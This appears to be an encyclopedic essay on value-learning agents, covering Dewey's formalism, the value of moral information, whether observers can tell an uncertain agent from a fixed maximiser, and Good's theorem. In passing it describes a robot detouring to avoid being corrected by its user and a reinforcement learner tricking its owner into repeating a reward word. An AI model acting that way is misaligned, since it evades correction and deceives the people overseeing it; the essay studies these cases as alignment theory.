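# Whether value-learning agents seek information about their own utility function

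## Agents that are unsure of their own utility function

A value learner is an agent that is unsure what its utility function is and treats some of what it observes as evidence about it. A utility function assigns every outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Machine-learning papers often say "reward function" instead, and the difference seldom matters for this topic. In textbook decision theory, an agent has one settled utility function and is uncertain only about the world, such as tomorrow's weather or the cards in another player's hand. A value learner also assigns probabilities to several candidate utility functions and updates those probabilities as evidence arrives.

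Whether an agent that is unsure of its own utility function will seek evidence about it depends on how its designers represent the uncertainty, how hard the evidence is to get, and whether any possible finding would change what the agent does. Finding out what it values would help the agent pursue it, which is a reason to expect the agent to look. A further question is whether an observer could tell from the agent's behaviour that it wants to know.

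Nobody can write down human values in full, so one common proposal is to build a machine that starts out uncertain about them and learns them from people. Much of the proposal's appeal comes from the expectation that an uncertain machine would ask before acting. Engineers already build on this idea. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes an assistant that estimates the gain from acting at once and the gain from acting after the user answers a question, minus a penalty for asking. People are often unsure what they value too, and a machine that learns from them has to cope with that.

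### Dewey's value learner and later versions

Daniel Dewey gave value learners their formal definition in *Learning What to Value* (2011). His target was reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts to maximise the reward it expects to receive. Dewey argued that this goal does not match human goals, so that a very capable reinforcement learner would often work at cross-purposes to the people around it. He replaced the reward with a pool of possible utility functions and a rule that fixes how probable each one is, given what the agent has done and seen. In lightly simplified notation, the agent picks the action

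$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_h P(h \mid \text{past}, a) \sum_U P(U \mid h)\, U(h)$$

Here $h$ runs over complete histories, each a record of every action and observation in the agent's lifetime. For each history, the agent adds up the utilities that the candidate functions $U$ assign to it, weighting each candidate by its probability given that history. It then averages the results over the histories that might follow from the action. The design extends AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical idealisation of a reinforcement learner, to utilities over whole histories. The theory of such agents is still unfinished. For example, some of the agent's hypotheses predict only the start of a history, and it is unclear what utility a history that breaks off should get. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) work on this problem in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*.

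In the formula, $P(U \mid h)$ depends on the whole history, including observations the agent has yet to make. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, showed why this matters in an essay on Arbital, a website of explanations about AI alignment. In his example, a robot must deliver an item and assigns 60% probability to the user wanting it at home and 40% to the user wanting it at the office. Delivering it to the right place scores 1, and delivering it to the wrong place scores 0. One route home passes the restaurant where the user is eating, and the user will speak up if the robot is heading the wrong way.

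If the robot adopts its best guess, "home", as its utility function, it expects a utility of 1 from avoiding the user and 0.6 from meeting them, since they may send it to the office. It will therefore give up some utility on a detour to avoid being corrected. Under Dewey's definition, the same robot expects 0.6 from avoiding the user and 1 from meeting them, a gain of 0.4, because it scores the office delivery by the utility function it would then believe is correct.

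Nick Bostrom's later version, in *Superintelligence* (2014), places the uncertainty slightly differently. According to *Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group summary of the passage, the agent has a prior over possible worlds and a second prior over which values are correct in each world. The summary also contrasts this agent with a reinforcement learner, using the example of an AI whose owner calls certain actions "friendly". A reinforcement learner would come to value hearing the word and would be willing to trick the owner into repeating it. A value learner would treat the word as evidence about which values are correct, and tricking the owner would make that evidence unreliable.

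Stuart Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015) uses the same structure. Armstrong writes $C(u)$ for the proposition that $u$ is the correct utility function and weights each $u$ in world $w$ by $P(C(u) \mid w)$. He criticizes Dewey for grouping together worlds that the agent cannot tell apart. The weights need not be 0 or 1 even in a fully described world, so an agent could learn every relevant fact and still be unsure which utility function is correct.

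Armstrong also defines a moral fact as any fact that the agent's programming makes relevant to its morality, which leaves open whether morality is objective. If programmers build a machine to treat their "yes" and "no" as decisive, what they would answer is a moral fact for that machine. In *Moral uncertainty*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines an agent for which eating cake is worth 8 if Lee Harvey Oswald shot John F. Kennedy and 10 if he did not, which gives the agent a reason to study political history.

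According to Yudkowsky, an agent's uncertainty about its utility function affects its behavior only if some conceivable observation could bear on which function is correct. Suppose the correct one of two utility functions depends on how a coin landed inside a sealed box, and an explosion has since destroyed the box and the coin. The agent will then behave as though it had a single constant utility function, the weighted average of the two.

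For humans, the evidence is more varied. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) uses "moral information" to mean anything that ought to change one's confidence in some fundamental moral proposition, such as an argument, an experience or an intuition. Here, "moral evidence" means any observation that changes an agent's probabilities over utility functions, whether the agent is a human or a machine.

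### The unsure agent and the observer

Discussions of value learning involve two parties that are easy to confuse. One is the agent that is unsure of its own values, and the other is an observer, human or machine, who tries to work out what that agent values. Rohin Shah's essay *What is ambitious value learning?* concerns the observer, in this case an AI that derives an explicit utility function from human behaviour and then maximises it.

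The observer's task is usually called inverse reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) defines it as finding the reward function that best explains an expert's behaviour, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning, which derives behaviour from rewards. The review *Inverse Optimization* (2021) traces the problem to Stuart Russell in 1998 and to Andrew Ng and Russell in 2000. Behaviour alone does not determine the reward function, because several reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. Even a reward of zero everywhere fits, as *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) points out, because every behaviour is then optimal.

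An AI that learns a person's values in order to serve them observes the person and is also a value learner in Dewey's sense, since its own utility function is whatever the person's turns out to be. Even so, the AI's uncertainty about the person's state of mind can differ from the person's uncertainty about her own utility function. Suppose Alice is evenly split between two utility functions. An AI could know everything about her state of mind and still not know which function is correct, because she doesn't know either. Or Alice could be quite certain of her utility function while the AI doesn't know what it is. So "the value learner seeks information about human values" could mean that the AI questions Alice, that Alice consults a philosopher, or that the AI sends her to one, and the arguments for these claims differ.

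### What evidence is worth to Alice

Let Alice give probability 0.5 to each of two utility functions, $u_1$ and $u_2$, and let her choose once among three options.

| Option | Score on $u_1$ | Score on $u_2$ | Expected utility at 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 |

With no further evidence she takes C, the safe compromise. A fixed maximiser, an agent certain that its utility function is the average of $u_1$ and $u_2$, would do the same. If she could first learn for certain which function is hers, she would choose A or B accordingly and score 10 either way. This knowledge would raise her expected score from 6 to 10, so she should be willing to give up as much as 4 points to get it.

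That figure of 4 is the value of information. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) defines this as the expected utility of an ideal reasoner who sees the signal before choosing, minus the expected utility of the same reasoner without the signal. A well-known theorem holds that, for such a reasoner, this value is never negative when the signal is free. The usual versions of the theorem assume that the reasoner's values are settled. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) sets out to relax that assumption.

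One can also measure evidence by how much uncertainty it removes, with no reference to any decision. The standard measure of uncertainty is entropy. If the candidates have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots$, the entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Alice's even split has an entropy of 1 bit. An 80/20 split would have about 0.72 bits, and certainty would have 0. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) requires any measure of an agent's uncertainty to be zero under certainty and not to increase on average with new information. Entropy meets both requirements, though a particular piece of evidence can still raise it. If someone is 90% sure of $u_1$ and then meets equally strong evidence for $u_2$, she drops back to 50/50 and her entropy rises from 0.47 bits to 1.

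Mutual information is the average fall in entropy that a signal produces. Suppose Alice can consult an adviser who names the correct utility function 80% of the time, whichever it is. Either answer moves her from 50/50 to 80/20, which reduces her entropy from 1 bit to about 0.72 bits, so the signal carries about 0.28 bits. If the adviser names $u_1$, option A has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 = 8, which beats the 6 from C. By symmetry, B offers 8 if the adviser names $u_2$. The advice therefore raises her expected utility by 8 − 6 = 2.

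With an adviser who is right 60% of the time, Alice's probabilities move to 60/40, and the favoured option's expected utility rises to 6. That only ties with C, so although she has learned something, she gains nothing by switching and the advice is worth nothing.

| Adviser is right | Mutual information | Best expected utility after advice | Value of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 0.03 bits | 6 | 0 |
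| 70% | 0.12 bits | 7 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.28 bits | 8 | 2 |
| 100% | 1 bit | 10 | 4 |

Raising C's score makes the advice less valuable without changing how many bits it supplies. If C scores 9 on both functions instead of 6, the perfect adviser still supplies a full bit, but the advice is worth only 1. If C scores 11, Alice will take C whatever she hears, so the same bit is worth zero. An agent that maximises expected utility seeks evidence for its expected value, not for the number of bits it supplies. An agent that seems incurious about its own values may just have a good compromise available.

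MacAskill and colleagues find the same pattern in a more realistic case. The head of a foundation can spend $10 million on either malaria nets or a campaign to free hens from cages. She is 99% sure that the hens' conditions have no moral value and gives 1% credence to the view that a cage-free life for one hen is worth a hundredth of a year of healthy human life. Given those beliefs, the nets provide 100,000 healthy years, while the campaign provides an expected equivalent of 38,000. She should pay up to $3.7 million to learn for certain which view is right. If she can only consult the philosophical literature, and trusts it to be right 90% of the time, she should pay up to about $2.3 million. At 75%, the limit is about $0.3 million. At 70%, she should pay nothing, because she would fund the nets whatever the philosophers concluded. MacAskill and colleagues say they invented the credences,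 but they took the costs from real charities. A 1% chance of being wrong justifies spending millions in this example because the error would be so large.

### The need for a common scale

All these calculations add points on $u_1$ to points on $u_2$. That makes sense only if a point on one function matters as much as a point on the other, and the preferences behind the functions don't guarantee this. In standard theory, a utility function summarizes preferences, including preferences among gambles. Multiplying every score by ten, or adding a constant to all of them, doesn't change which preferences the function represents. But rescaling one of the candidate functions generally changes how the agent ranks its options overall, as Hänni and Popper (2023) explain in *Constraints on rational decision-making under moral uncertainty*.

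Alice's case shows this. If we multiply $u_2$ by ten, B is still best under $u_2$, A is still worst, and C is still six tenths of the way from A to B. But the expected utilities are now 5 for A, 50 for B and 33 for C, so she switches from C to B. She also chooses B whatever the adviser who is right 80% of the time tells her. Even if the adviser names $u_1$, B has an expected utility of 0.2 × 100 = 20, compared with 16.8 for C and 8 for A. The advice still carries 0.28 bits, but the change of units has reduced its value from 2 to 0.

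The problem is worse when it is hard to find a principled choice of units. MacAskill and colleagues consider Harry, who is deciding whether to eat chicken and has some credence in the view that animal and human welfare count equally. One can reach that view from ordinary morality by raising the value of animals or by lowering the value of humans. With the numbers in their book, raising the value of animals rules out chicken once Harry's credence in the view reaches about 1%, while lowering the value of humans rules it out only at about 99%.

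A common unit that looks natural can also let one theory decide the choice even when the agent thinks that theory is very unlikely. The philosopher Brian Hedden, whom they quote, compares the view that total happiness matters with the view that average happiness matters, and treats one unit of total happiness as equal to one unit of average happiness. An agent who could raise the population from 6 to 24 billion while halving average happiness would then have to do so unless she was more than 99.9999999916% confident that the average is what counts.

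Hänni and Popper give a good defence of averaging, using a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Suppose the moral theories and the decision-maker each rank gambles consistently, and she never goes against a preference that all the theories share. Then her utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs, with no negative weights. But the theorem does not determine the weights, and each weight is a probability multiplied by a scale. If Alice gives $u_2$ a probability of one half and multiplies its values by ten, she acts just as she would if she gave the original $u_2$ a probability of ten elevenths.

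One remedy is to rescale the candidates so that their scores have the same variance across the options. In the example this restores the original numbers, since both functions assign the scores 10, 6 and 0. MacAskill and colleagues recommend this method for theories that cannot otherwise be compared. They deny that it explains comparisons in general, and they think many comparisons are straightforward. For example, two utilitarians who disagree only about whether animals count can agree on the value of saving a human life. Comparisons do seem straightforward for candidates that differ on a single point, and Alice's $u_1$ and $u_2$ are best read that way. For candidates with little in common, equal variance looks more like a convention, and the scaling changes whenever an option is added.

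A machine's designers fix the relative scale of its possible utility functions when they write them down, whether or not they notice. Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman ran into this problem when they trained agents in simple environments for *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2021), and they list trading off incomparable reward functions as an unsolved technical complication. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Peter Eckersley argues that a powerful AI should not have a utility function, because some objectives cannot be reduced to one another. If he is right about a given pair of objectives, an adviser could still reduce Alice's uncertainty between them by a measurable number of bits, but there would be no fact about how much the advice was worth to her.

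## Whether behaviour can reveal that someone is unsure of their values

*Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) argued that the same behaviour fits many combinations of values and irrationality. Later that year, on 11 July, forum user steven0461 posted a short argument that a problem would remain even if everyone were perfectly rational. Two rational people could act alike and still need different kinds of help, because one of them hasn't yet found out what she values.

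In the post, Alice is a value learner, and Bob is a fixed maximiser whose utility function is a weighted sum of her candidate functions, with weights that happen to equal the probabilities she assigns them. A talk with a moral philosopher might lead Alice to drop every candidate but one. In the post's scenario, however, her information stays the same while someone is inferring her values, and she does nothing to get more, perhaps because she can't. Under that condition, Alice and Bob do the same things for different reasons.

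### Why Alice and Bob choose alike

The proof takes a few lines and uses Dewey's formula for a value learner. Let $\pi$ be a plan that fixes what a person will do in every situation she might meet. With $h$ again standing for a complete history, the plan's value to Alice is

$$V_{\text{Alice}}(\pi) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_i P(U_i \mid h)\, U_i(h)$$

If no moral evidence can arrive, no history changes her probabilities. So $P(U_i \mid h)$ equals her present probability $p_i$ in every history, and

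$$V_{\text{Alice}}(\pi) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_i p_i\, U_i(h) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\, U_{\text{Bob}}(h) = V_{\text{Bob}}(\pi)$$

Every plan has the same value for Alice as for Bob, so they rank all plans the same way. The proof assumes they have the same beliefs about the world and break ties the same way. It holds for any number of candidate utility functions, any sequence of choices and any gambles.

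In the running example, where Alice is evenly split between $u_1$ and $u_2$, she and Bob both take C, which they value at 6. Adding options to the menu won't help an observer tell them apart. If option D scores 12 on $u_1$ and 1 on $u_2$, both value it at 6.5 and switch to it. Both value any gamble between A and B at 5. Ordinary news about the world doesn't help either. If they hear that C has a 30% chance of failing and delivering nothing, they both lower its value to 4.2 and abandon it.

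The two people's records will match even if the observer watches for a lifetime, has unlimited computing power and knows that both people are rational. The argument is therefore hard to dismiss as one about small samples or crude algorithms.

The proof needs a slightly stronger condition than the one in the post. If Alice wrongly expects a philosopher to call tomorrow, she may put off her choice today, while Bob sees no reason to wait. Their behaviour then differs even though no evidence ever arrives. michaelcohen (2023), in *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, states the condition in terms of expectations. An agent that expects no future observation to change its probabilities will act on the weighted mixture, however unsure it is about its utility function.

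Another person in the 2018 discussion raised the related case of someone who badly wants cake and is just as determined to diet. Such a person may do nothing, and an observer will see no trace of either desire. Similarly, if the menu contains only A and B, Alice's two candidate functions cancel out and she is indifferent, just like a person who doesn't care about anything on the menu. Yet for Alice one option is worth 10 and the other 0, and she would care a great deal which one she got if she knew which was which.

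### What the difference means for someone who wants to help

Treating Alice as if she were Bob does no harm as long as nobody knows more than she does, because a helper should give either of them C. It becomes a problem when the helper learns something Alice doesn't know. Suppose the helper finds out that if this person is a value learner, her correct utility function is $u_1$. The options then have the following values.

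| The helper gives | Worth to Alice, if $u_1$ is correct | Worth to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 |
| B | 0 | 5 |
| C | 6 | 6 |

Alice loses 4 points if the helper mistakes her for Bob and gives her C, while Bob loses 1 if the helper mistakes him for Alice and gives him A. If the helper assigns probability $q$ to the person being Alice, the expected value of A is $10q + 5(1-q)$, which exceeds 6 once $q$ passes 20%. So the helper can act well while still quite unsure whether the person is Alice or Bob. The threshold depends on how good the compromise, C, is. If C scored 9 on both functions, the helper should choose A only if it were more than 80% sure that the person was Alice.

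These sums put Alice's points and Bob's points on a common scale, which raises several difficulties, one of which is harmless here. If someone weights $u_2$ ten times as heavily as $u_1$, her choices don't show whether the weight comes from probability or from scale. But evidence that is four times as likely if $u_1$ is correct will move the weights from 1:10 to 4:10 in either case. Two value learners with the same weights will therefore respond to the same evidence in the same way, provided they agree on how strong it is. Bob's weights stay at 1:10, so the observer still has to distinguish him from Alice, even though the source of the weights can be ignored.

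One commenter on the post suggested that the helper could tell Alice what it has learned and watch what she does. This works if Alice can follow the explanation, there is time to give it, and the helper already suspects that she might be a value learner. An AI that has modelled her as Bob will calculate that the news is worth nothing to her, because on that model no finding about $u_1$ or $u_2$ would change what she wants.

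### When Alice can look for evidence

Rohin Shah objected that Alice and Bob do behave differently, because Alice will seek information about her utility function and Bob will not. He agreed that any method of value learning must allow for people who don't know their own values, but denied that such people are indistinguishable from people who maximise a known utility function. Another commenter argued that, under reasonable assumptions, Alice would be irrational to act like Bob. If she only maximises her current weighted sum, she exploits what she already believes and never explores, when she should be reading philosophy papers.

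The author replied to both that he had meant to exclude such opportunities by assumption. He had in mind questions for which no philosophy papers or other sources are available, and the AI knows this. If Alice can't get more information, her behaviour won't depend on whether she would find it useful, so nobody can infer from her behaviour that she would. He conceded that practical cases might not be like this, but he thought there would be a problem if even one aspect of a person's utility function were.

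The reply defends the argument by narrowing it, and the narrower version may not apply to much of ordinary life. *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* proposes that people learn what they value from a physiological reward signal, which is evidence about their values but not identical to them. If that is right, Alice gets moral evidence whenever she tries a new food or job. Her choices will shift as she learns, while Bob, whose utility function is settled, has nothing of that kind to learn. So on questions of taste, the assumption that her information stays the same would hold only briefly.

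This condition is easier to satisfy on questions that Alice can't settle by experience. For example, nobody can experience whether a world of 24 billion people at half the average happiness is better than a world of 6 billion. Arguments about the question could still change Alice's view, but she may have read them all without changing it. Yudkowsky's example of the destroyed coin satisfies the condition more clearly.

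The author could also strengthen the reply by adding that Alice will behave like Bob when evidence is available but not worth having. The foundation head in MacAskill and colleagues' example is unsure whether hens matter, but she has no reason to pay for advice that she trusts to be right only 70% of the time. On that decision, she would look the same to an observer as someone whose values were settled. Shah's objection therefore works best when Alice can get good evidence cheaply and has a decision that depends on it, because an observer can then look at what she pays for and which options she keeps open.

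### What an observer can learn from breakfast

Paul Christiano's objection applies even if Alice never looks for evidence. He wrote that she differs from Bob in how she would respond to moral facts, so the question is whether an AI can learn that. It obviously could if it ever saw her learn anything about morality. It could also learn from any observation that carries information about how she would respond, which he thought included every observation for a sufficiently capable reasoner. By watching Alice eat breakfast, for example, the AI learns something about her brain, which helps it predict what she would do in other situations. He added that the AI would tend to create situations in which she learned moral facts, and concluded that the problem would arise only if designers severely restricted the AI.

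Shah later said that he agreed with Christiano's comment and that it made the same point as his own. But the two objections differ. If Alice has no way to get moral evidence, she can't seek it, which answers Shah's objection. It doesn't answer Christiano's, because a person who never meets a moral fact still has some disposition to respond to one, and that disposition may show elsewhere in their behaviour.

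To see how a trace would work, suppose that 70% of value learners have a certain habit, such as changing their order after the waiter has left, and that 40% of fixed maximisers have it. These figures are invented. Let the observer begin by thinking that the person is equally likely to be either type. Before looking, the observer expects to see the habit with probability $0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.55$. If the habit appears, Bayes' rule gives

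$$P(\text{learner} \mid \text{habit}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.7}{0.55} \approx 0.64$$

If the habit doesn't appear, the probability falls to $0.15 / 0.45 \approx 0.33$. The observer's uncertainty about the person's type starts at 1 bit and falls to about 0.946 bits if the habit is present or 0.918 bits if it is absent. These average to 0.933 bits, so the observation provides about 0.07 bits of information on average.

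That is very little, but small amounts add up. Suppose the observer checks ten different habits, each with the same 70% and 40% frequencies, and finds seven of them. Each habit that is present multiplies the odds in favour of a value learner by 0.7/0.4 = 1.75, and each one that is absent multiplies them by 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. Together they multiply the odds by about 6.3, which takes an observer from 50% to 86%. An observer who began at 10% would reach 41%, well above the 20% at which the helper in the earlier example should switch from C to A. With fourteen habits out of twenty, an observer who began at 50% would reach 98%.

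This arithmetic requires the habits to be independent once the person's type is fixed. If Alice always changes her breakfast order, the observer learns almost nothing new from the second morning. The evidence builds up only if the observer can find many separate traces of the difference, and Christiano's comment includes no estimate of their number or strength.

A choice that both types make equally often carries no information about which type made it. If 70% of learners and 70% of fixed maximisers have a habit, seeing it multiplies the odds by 1 and leaves the observer at 50%. The proof above shows that Alice's choices are of this kind. She and Bob both take C with certainty, so seeing C doesn't help the observer tell them apart.

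Even so, a person's choices can carry some information about her type in a mixed population. The proof shows that every Alice could have a matching Bob, but not that matching Bobs are as common as Alices. Suppose everyone weights $u_1$ and $u_2$ either evenly or nine to one in favour of one, and that 70% of value learners have even weights, compared with 40% of fixed maximisers. Someone with even weights takes C, and someone with nine-to-one weights takes A or B. Seeing a person take C then raises the probability that she is a value learner to 64%, just as the habit did.

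But once the observer knows the person's weights, seeing more menus won't move the figure from 64%, because a value learner and a fixed maximiser with those weights would make the same choices. So steven0461 was right that choices alone can't show whether someone is unsure of their values, provided there is no moral evidence. Christiano's objection depends on traces that the person's weights don't fully explain, and those have to come from something other than ideal choice.

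### What the observer has to assume beforehand

In these calculations, mutual information depends on the observer's beliefs. The 0.07 bits came from the observer's prior, which included the frequencies of 70% and 40%. An observer with a different prior would get a different number from Alice's breakfast.

In the extreme case, the prior treats the person's type as unconnected with anything the observer will ever see. Write $D$ for all the data. If $P(D \mid \text{learner}) = P(D \mid \text{fixed})$ for every possible $D$, then

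$$P(\text{learner} \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid \text{learner})\,P(\text{learner})}{P(D)} = P(\text{learner})$$

An observer who starts at 50% with this prior stays at 50% even after watching Alice eat breakfast every day of her life, scanning her whole brain and seeing a recording of her changing her mind in a philosophy seminar. The prior rules out in advance that any of this is evidence, though an observer with a different prior might find many clues in the same data.

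Many programs for inverse reinforcement learning assume, as Armstrong and Mindermann describe, that people choose noisily, with a probability proportional to the exponential of an action's value, so worse mistakes are rarer. If Alice and Bob assign the same value to every action, this model gives them the same probability of every action, mistakes included. A program that considers only utility functions and noise levels therefore has no separate hypothesis for Alice. It will report that the person maximises the average of $u_1$ and $u_2$, and more data will only increase the probability it gives to this conclusion.

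So Christiano's claim that everything is informative holds for a reasoner whose prior already connects brains, breakfasts and responses to moral argument, but not for Bayesian reasoners in general. A commenter on the original post similarly argued that for a machine to learn from data as well as people do, its designers must give it a prior as good as people's, and there is no guarantee that it can learn such a prior from data. Much of the human prior came with the structure of the brain instead. Designers can supply more data, but they don't know how much or what kind would be enough.

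Shah raised a related worry about agents that learn their own utility function. Commenting on michaelcohen's post, he wrote that the probability of an observation given a utility function is arbitrary and not a fact about the world, so designers cannot ensure they get it right. michaelcohen agreed that the probability is arbitrary but wasn't convinced that the difficulty was prohibitive.

The observer of Alice is in a somewhat better position, because they could use people whose type is already known to estimate whether value learners change their restaurant orders more often than fixed maximisers. For example, someone who stops eating meat after reading an argument about animal suffering looks like a value learner on that subject. An AI with access to many such histories could look for habits that go with this kind of change.

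It is harder to generalise from those subjects to ones on which nobody has received any evidence. Suppose the observer believes that 80% of people who are learners about diet are also learners about population size, compared with 30% of people whose views on diet are settled. If the observer thinks Alice is equally likely to be a learner or settled about diet, the probability that she is a learner about population size starts at 55%. Seeing her change her diet after an argument raises it to 80%. An observer who treats the two subjects as independent stays at 55%. By hypothesis, no one has ever been seen to respond to moral evidence about population size, so we cannot use records of people's responses to tell which observer is right. The 80% and 30% figures have to come from a theory of how people's minds work.

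### Alice as a chooser and as a physical system

The post's author did not answer Christiano. He guessed that Christiano was thinking of the person as a physical system and not just as an agent, but said he was confused about this and did not claim that Christiano was wrong.

An observer who models Alice only as a chooser looks at the options she had and what she picked, then tries to find values that make those picks sensible. The model leaves out how long she hesitated, what she muttered and which parts of her brain were active, or treats them as noise. It therefore can't distinguish between two people who make the same picks, and the proof shows that Alice and Bob make the same picks.

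An observer who models Alice as a physical system tries to explain how she came to make her picks. Her brain has to represent $u_1$ and $u_2$ separately, with a degree of confidence in each, because otherwise she couldn't shift towards $u_1$ when she heard good evidence for it. Bob's brain needs to represent only the average. These mechanisms produce the same output in a limited set of circumstances, just as two calculators running different programs might agree on every sum tried so far. They are likely to differ in some other respect, such as the time they take, the errors they make under pressure or how the person explains their choices. It would be surprising if a person's unresolved doubt about their values showed up only in philosophical discussion.

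One commenter on the original post recommended that a value learner first learn the psychological content that corresponds to a person's values, and only then build a utility function from it. The learner could then predict what the person would do in situations she had never faced.

A good enough physical model would also let the observer run experiments that Alice never undergoes. In *What is ambitious value learning?*, Shah considers an idealised setting in which the AI has unlimited data on a person's behaviour from simulated environments. If those environments include a visit from the philosopher, Alice changes course and Bob carries on. Behaviour can therefore separate them if it includes what they would do in all possible situations, but it may not if it includes only what they have done so far.

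The simulated philosopher doesn't need to be right, because the observer only has to see whether the simulated Alice changes her choice when she hears a good argument for $u_1$. But the result is harder to interpret, since people can also be talked into things. *Value Learning*, a reference page on the subject, lists as a challenge that human values are somewhat mutable and that a powerful AI could affect them. If the simulated person switches to A after an hour with an eloquent philosopher, she may be Alice, who has learned something about what she valued all along, but she could just as well be Bob, who has acquired new values. The helper should give Alice A. It is much less clear that it should give Bob A now because of a speech the real Bob has never heard.

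### When the person may be irrational

So far the observer has known that Alice and Bob are rational. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption and reach a broader result. They describe a person as a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is her reward function and $p$ is a planner that turns a reward function into a policy. A policy is a rule that fixes her action in every state. The planner contains all of her rationality and biases. The observer knows her policy $\dot\pi$ perfectly and wants to recover $R$. A pair is compatible with this knowledge if $p(R) = \dot\pi$.

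They then show that for any policy and any reward function there is a compatible planner. The proof is almost trivial. Take the planner that ignores its input and always outputs $\dot\pi$, and every reward function fits. For a person who always takes C, compatible descriptions include the following:

- a rational planner with the average of $u_1$ and $u_2$, which is Bob;
- a rational planner that doesn't know which function is correct, with $u_1$ or with $u_2$, which is Alice in either of her possible situations;
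- a planner that always does the worst thing available, with the negative of the average;
- a planner that takes C whatever the rewards are, with any reward function at all.

The first two are the ambiguity that steven0461 pointed out. The others appear only when the observer can't take rationality for granted.

Armstrong and Mindermann also work out how much damage this could do to an AI that acts on its best guess. They measure regret, the gap between what a policy achieves and what the best policy would have achieved on the true reward function. Whatever policy the AI chooses, its worst-case regret is at least half the largest regret any policy could have. If the reward function with the widest gap between its best and worst policies has a gap of 10, a policy that scores 7 points above the worst has a regret of 3 if that function is correct and 7 if its negative is correct. No policy can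 keep both regrets below 5, and the AI cannot rule out either function by watching the person, because her behaviour is compatible with both.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the usual remedy, preferring simple explanations, fails here. The degenerate pairs, such as one whose planner ignores rewards, are generally simpler than any realistic account of a human. Simplicity also doesn't generally distinguish a reward function from its negative. The observer needs what they call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the person's values or rationality that no amount of observation can supply.

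This still leaves room for inference about real people. *Figuring out what Alice wants*, which Armstrong posted a week after the exchange about Alice and Bob, uses a poker game to illustrate the result. A player who calls a bet may want money and expect to win, or she may be in love with her opponent and expect to lose to him. One hand of poker can't distinguish these explanations, but Armstrong grants that her behaviour towards him away from the table would normally show whether she loves him. Observers interpret that behaviour using shared assumptions about people that they rarely notice.

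Existing programs succeed in the same way. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss an experiment by Evans and colleagues, in which simulated agents walked around a grid looking for noodle shops, vegetarian cafés and doughnut stores. A program inferred both their tastes and their biases with decent accuracy, but it had only six kinds of planner to consider: an agent could be noisily rational, tempted off course by nearby doughnuts without foreseeing it, or tempted and aware of it, and each of these could know or not know which restaurants were open. Armstrong and Mindermann find it unsurprising that inference works when the list is so short. None of the six was unsure of its own tastes, so a program with that list would have had to describe Alice as something else.

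The result also limits Christiano's reply, though less than it might seem to. Suppose the AI does see Alice talk to a philosopher and switch from C to A. She may be a rational value learner who has updated, or a maximiser with fixed values and a gullible planner, who has been argued into a mistake. Both explanations fit her complete policy, so even with the observation that Christiano treats as decisive, the AI needs an assumption about what good reasoning looks like. For most people that assumption is easy to make. If she listened carefully, weighed the objections and stood by her new view a year later, few observers would call it a mistake. The conclusion depends more on the assumption when the philosopher is an AI that is very good at persuasion.

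Real people probably don't match either Alice or Bob exactly. steven0461 thought that humans resemble Alice on some points and Bob on others, and that theorists would have to address moral uncertainty explicitly to work out which is which. The commenter who suggested simply telling Alice what the helper knows thought the real difficulty was a third possibility, that she is unsure of her values and handles the uncertainty badly. Suppose she gives $u_1$ a probability of 55% and always acts on whichever function she finds likelier. She takes A, which has an expected utility of 5.5, and passes up C, which has 6. An observer who assumes she is rational will conclude that she gives $u_1$ a probability of at least 60%, because otherwise C would be the better choice. The observer has then overestimated her confidence in $u_1$ before considering whether she is a value learner.

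## The case that value learners seek information about their values

Alice and Bob act alike only while Alice expects no moral evidence. Once someone offers her some, she has a reason to accept it that Bob lacks. Her reason follows from the statistician I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never lowers the expected utility of a rational agent who sees it before choosing. London and Mohseni call the theorem a cornerstone of decision theory and note that Frank Ramsey had proved a special case four decades earlier. The theorem is usually stated for an agent that is unsure about the world, but the proof also works for one that is unsure about its own utility function.

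### Why free evidence never lowers expected utility

Suppose Alice gives her candidate utility functions $U_i$ the probabilities $p_i$. Before choosing, she can see a signal $s$, such as an adviser's verdict. If she chooses without it, the best she can expect is

$$V_0 = \max_a \sum_i p_i\, U_i(a)$$

If she waits for the signal, she can expect

$$V_1 = \sum_s P(s)\, \max_a \sum_i P(U_i \mid s)\, U_i(a)$$

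Let $a^*$ be the option she would choose now. Whatever the signal turns out to be, $a^*$ is still available, and she will drop it only for something that then looks better. So for every $s$,

$$\max_a \sum_i P(U_i \mid s)\, U_i(a) \;\ge\; \sum_i P(U_i \mid s)\, U_i(a^*)$$

Averaging both sides over the signals turns the left side into $V_1$. On the right, Alice's later probabilities average to her present ones because she updates by Bayes' rule, so the right side becomes $\sum_i p_i U_i(a^*)$, which is $V_0$. Therefore $V_1 \ge V_0$.

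The gain is strictly positive unless one option would be among the best after every possible signal. Alice gains from the 80% adviser but not from the 60% adviser, because C is still among the best options after either of the 60% adviser's verdicts. Bob gains nothing from any adviser because his utility function is settled.

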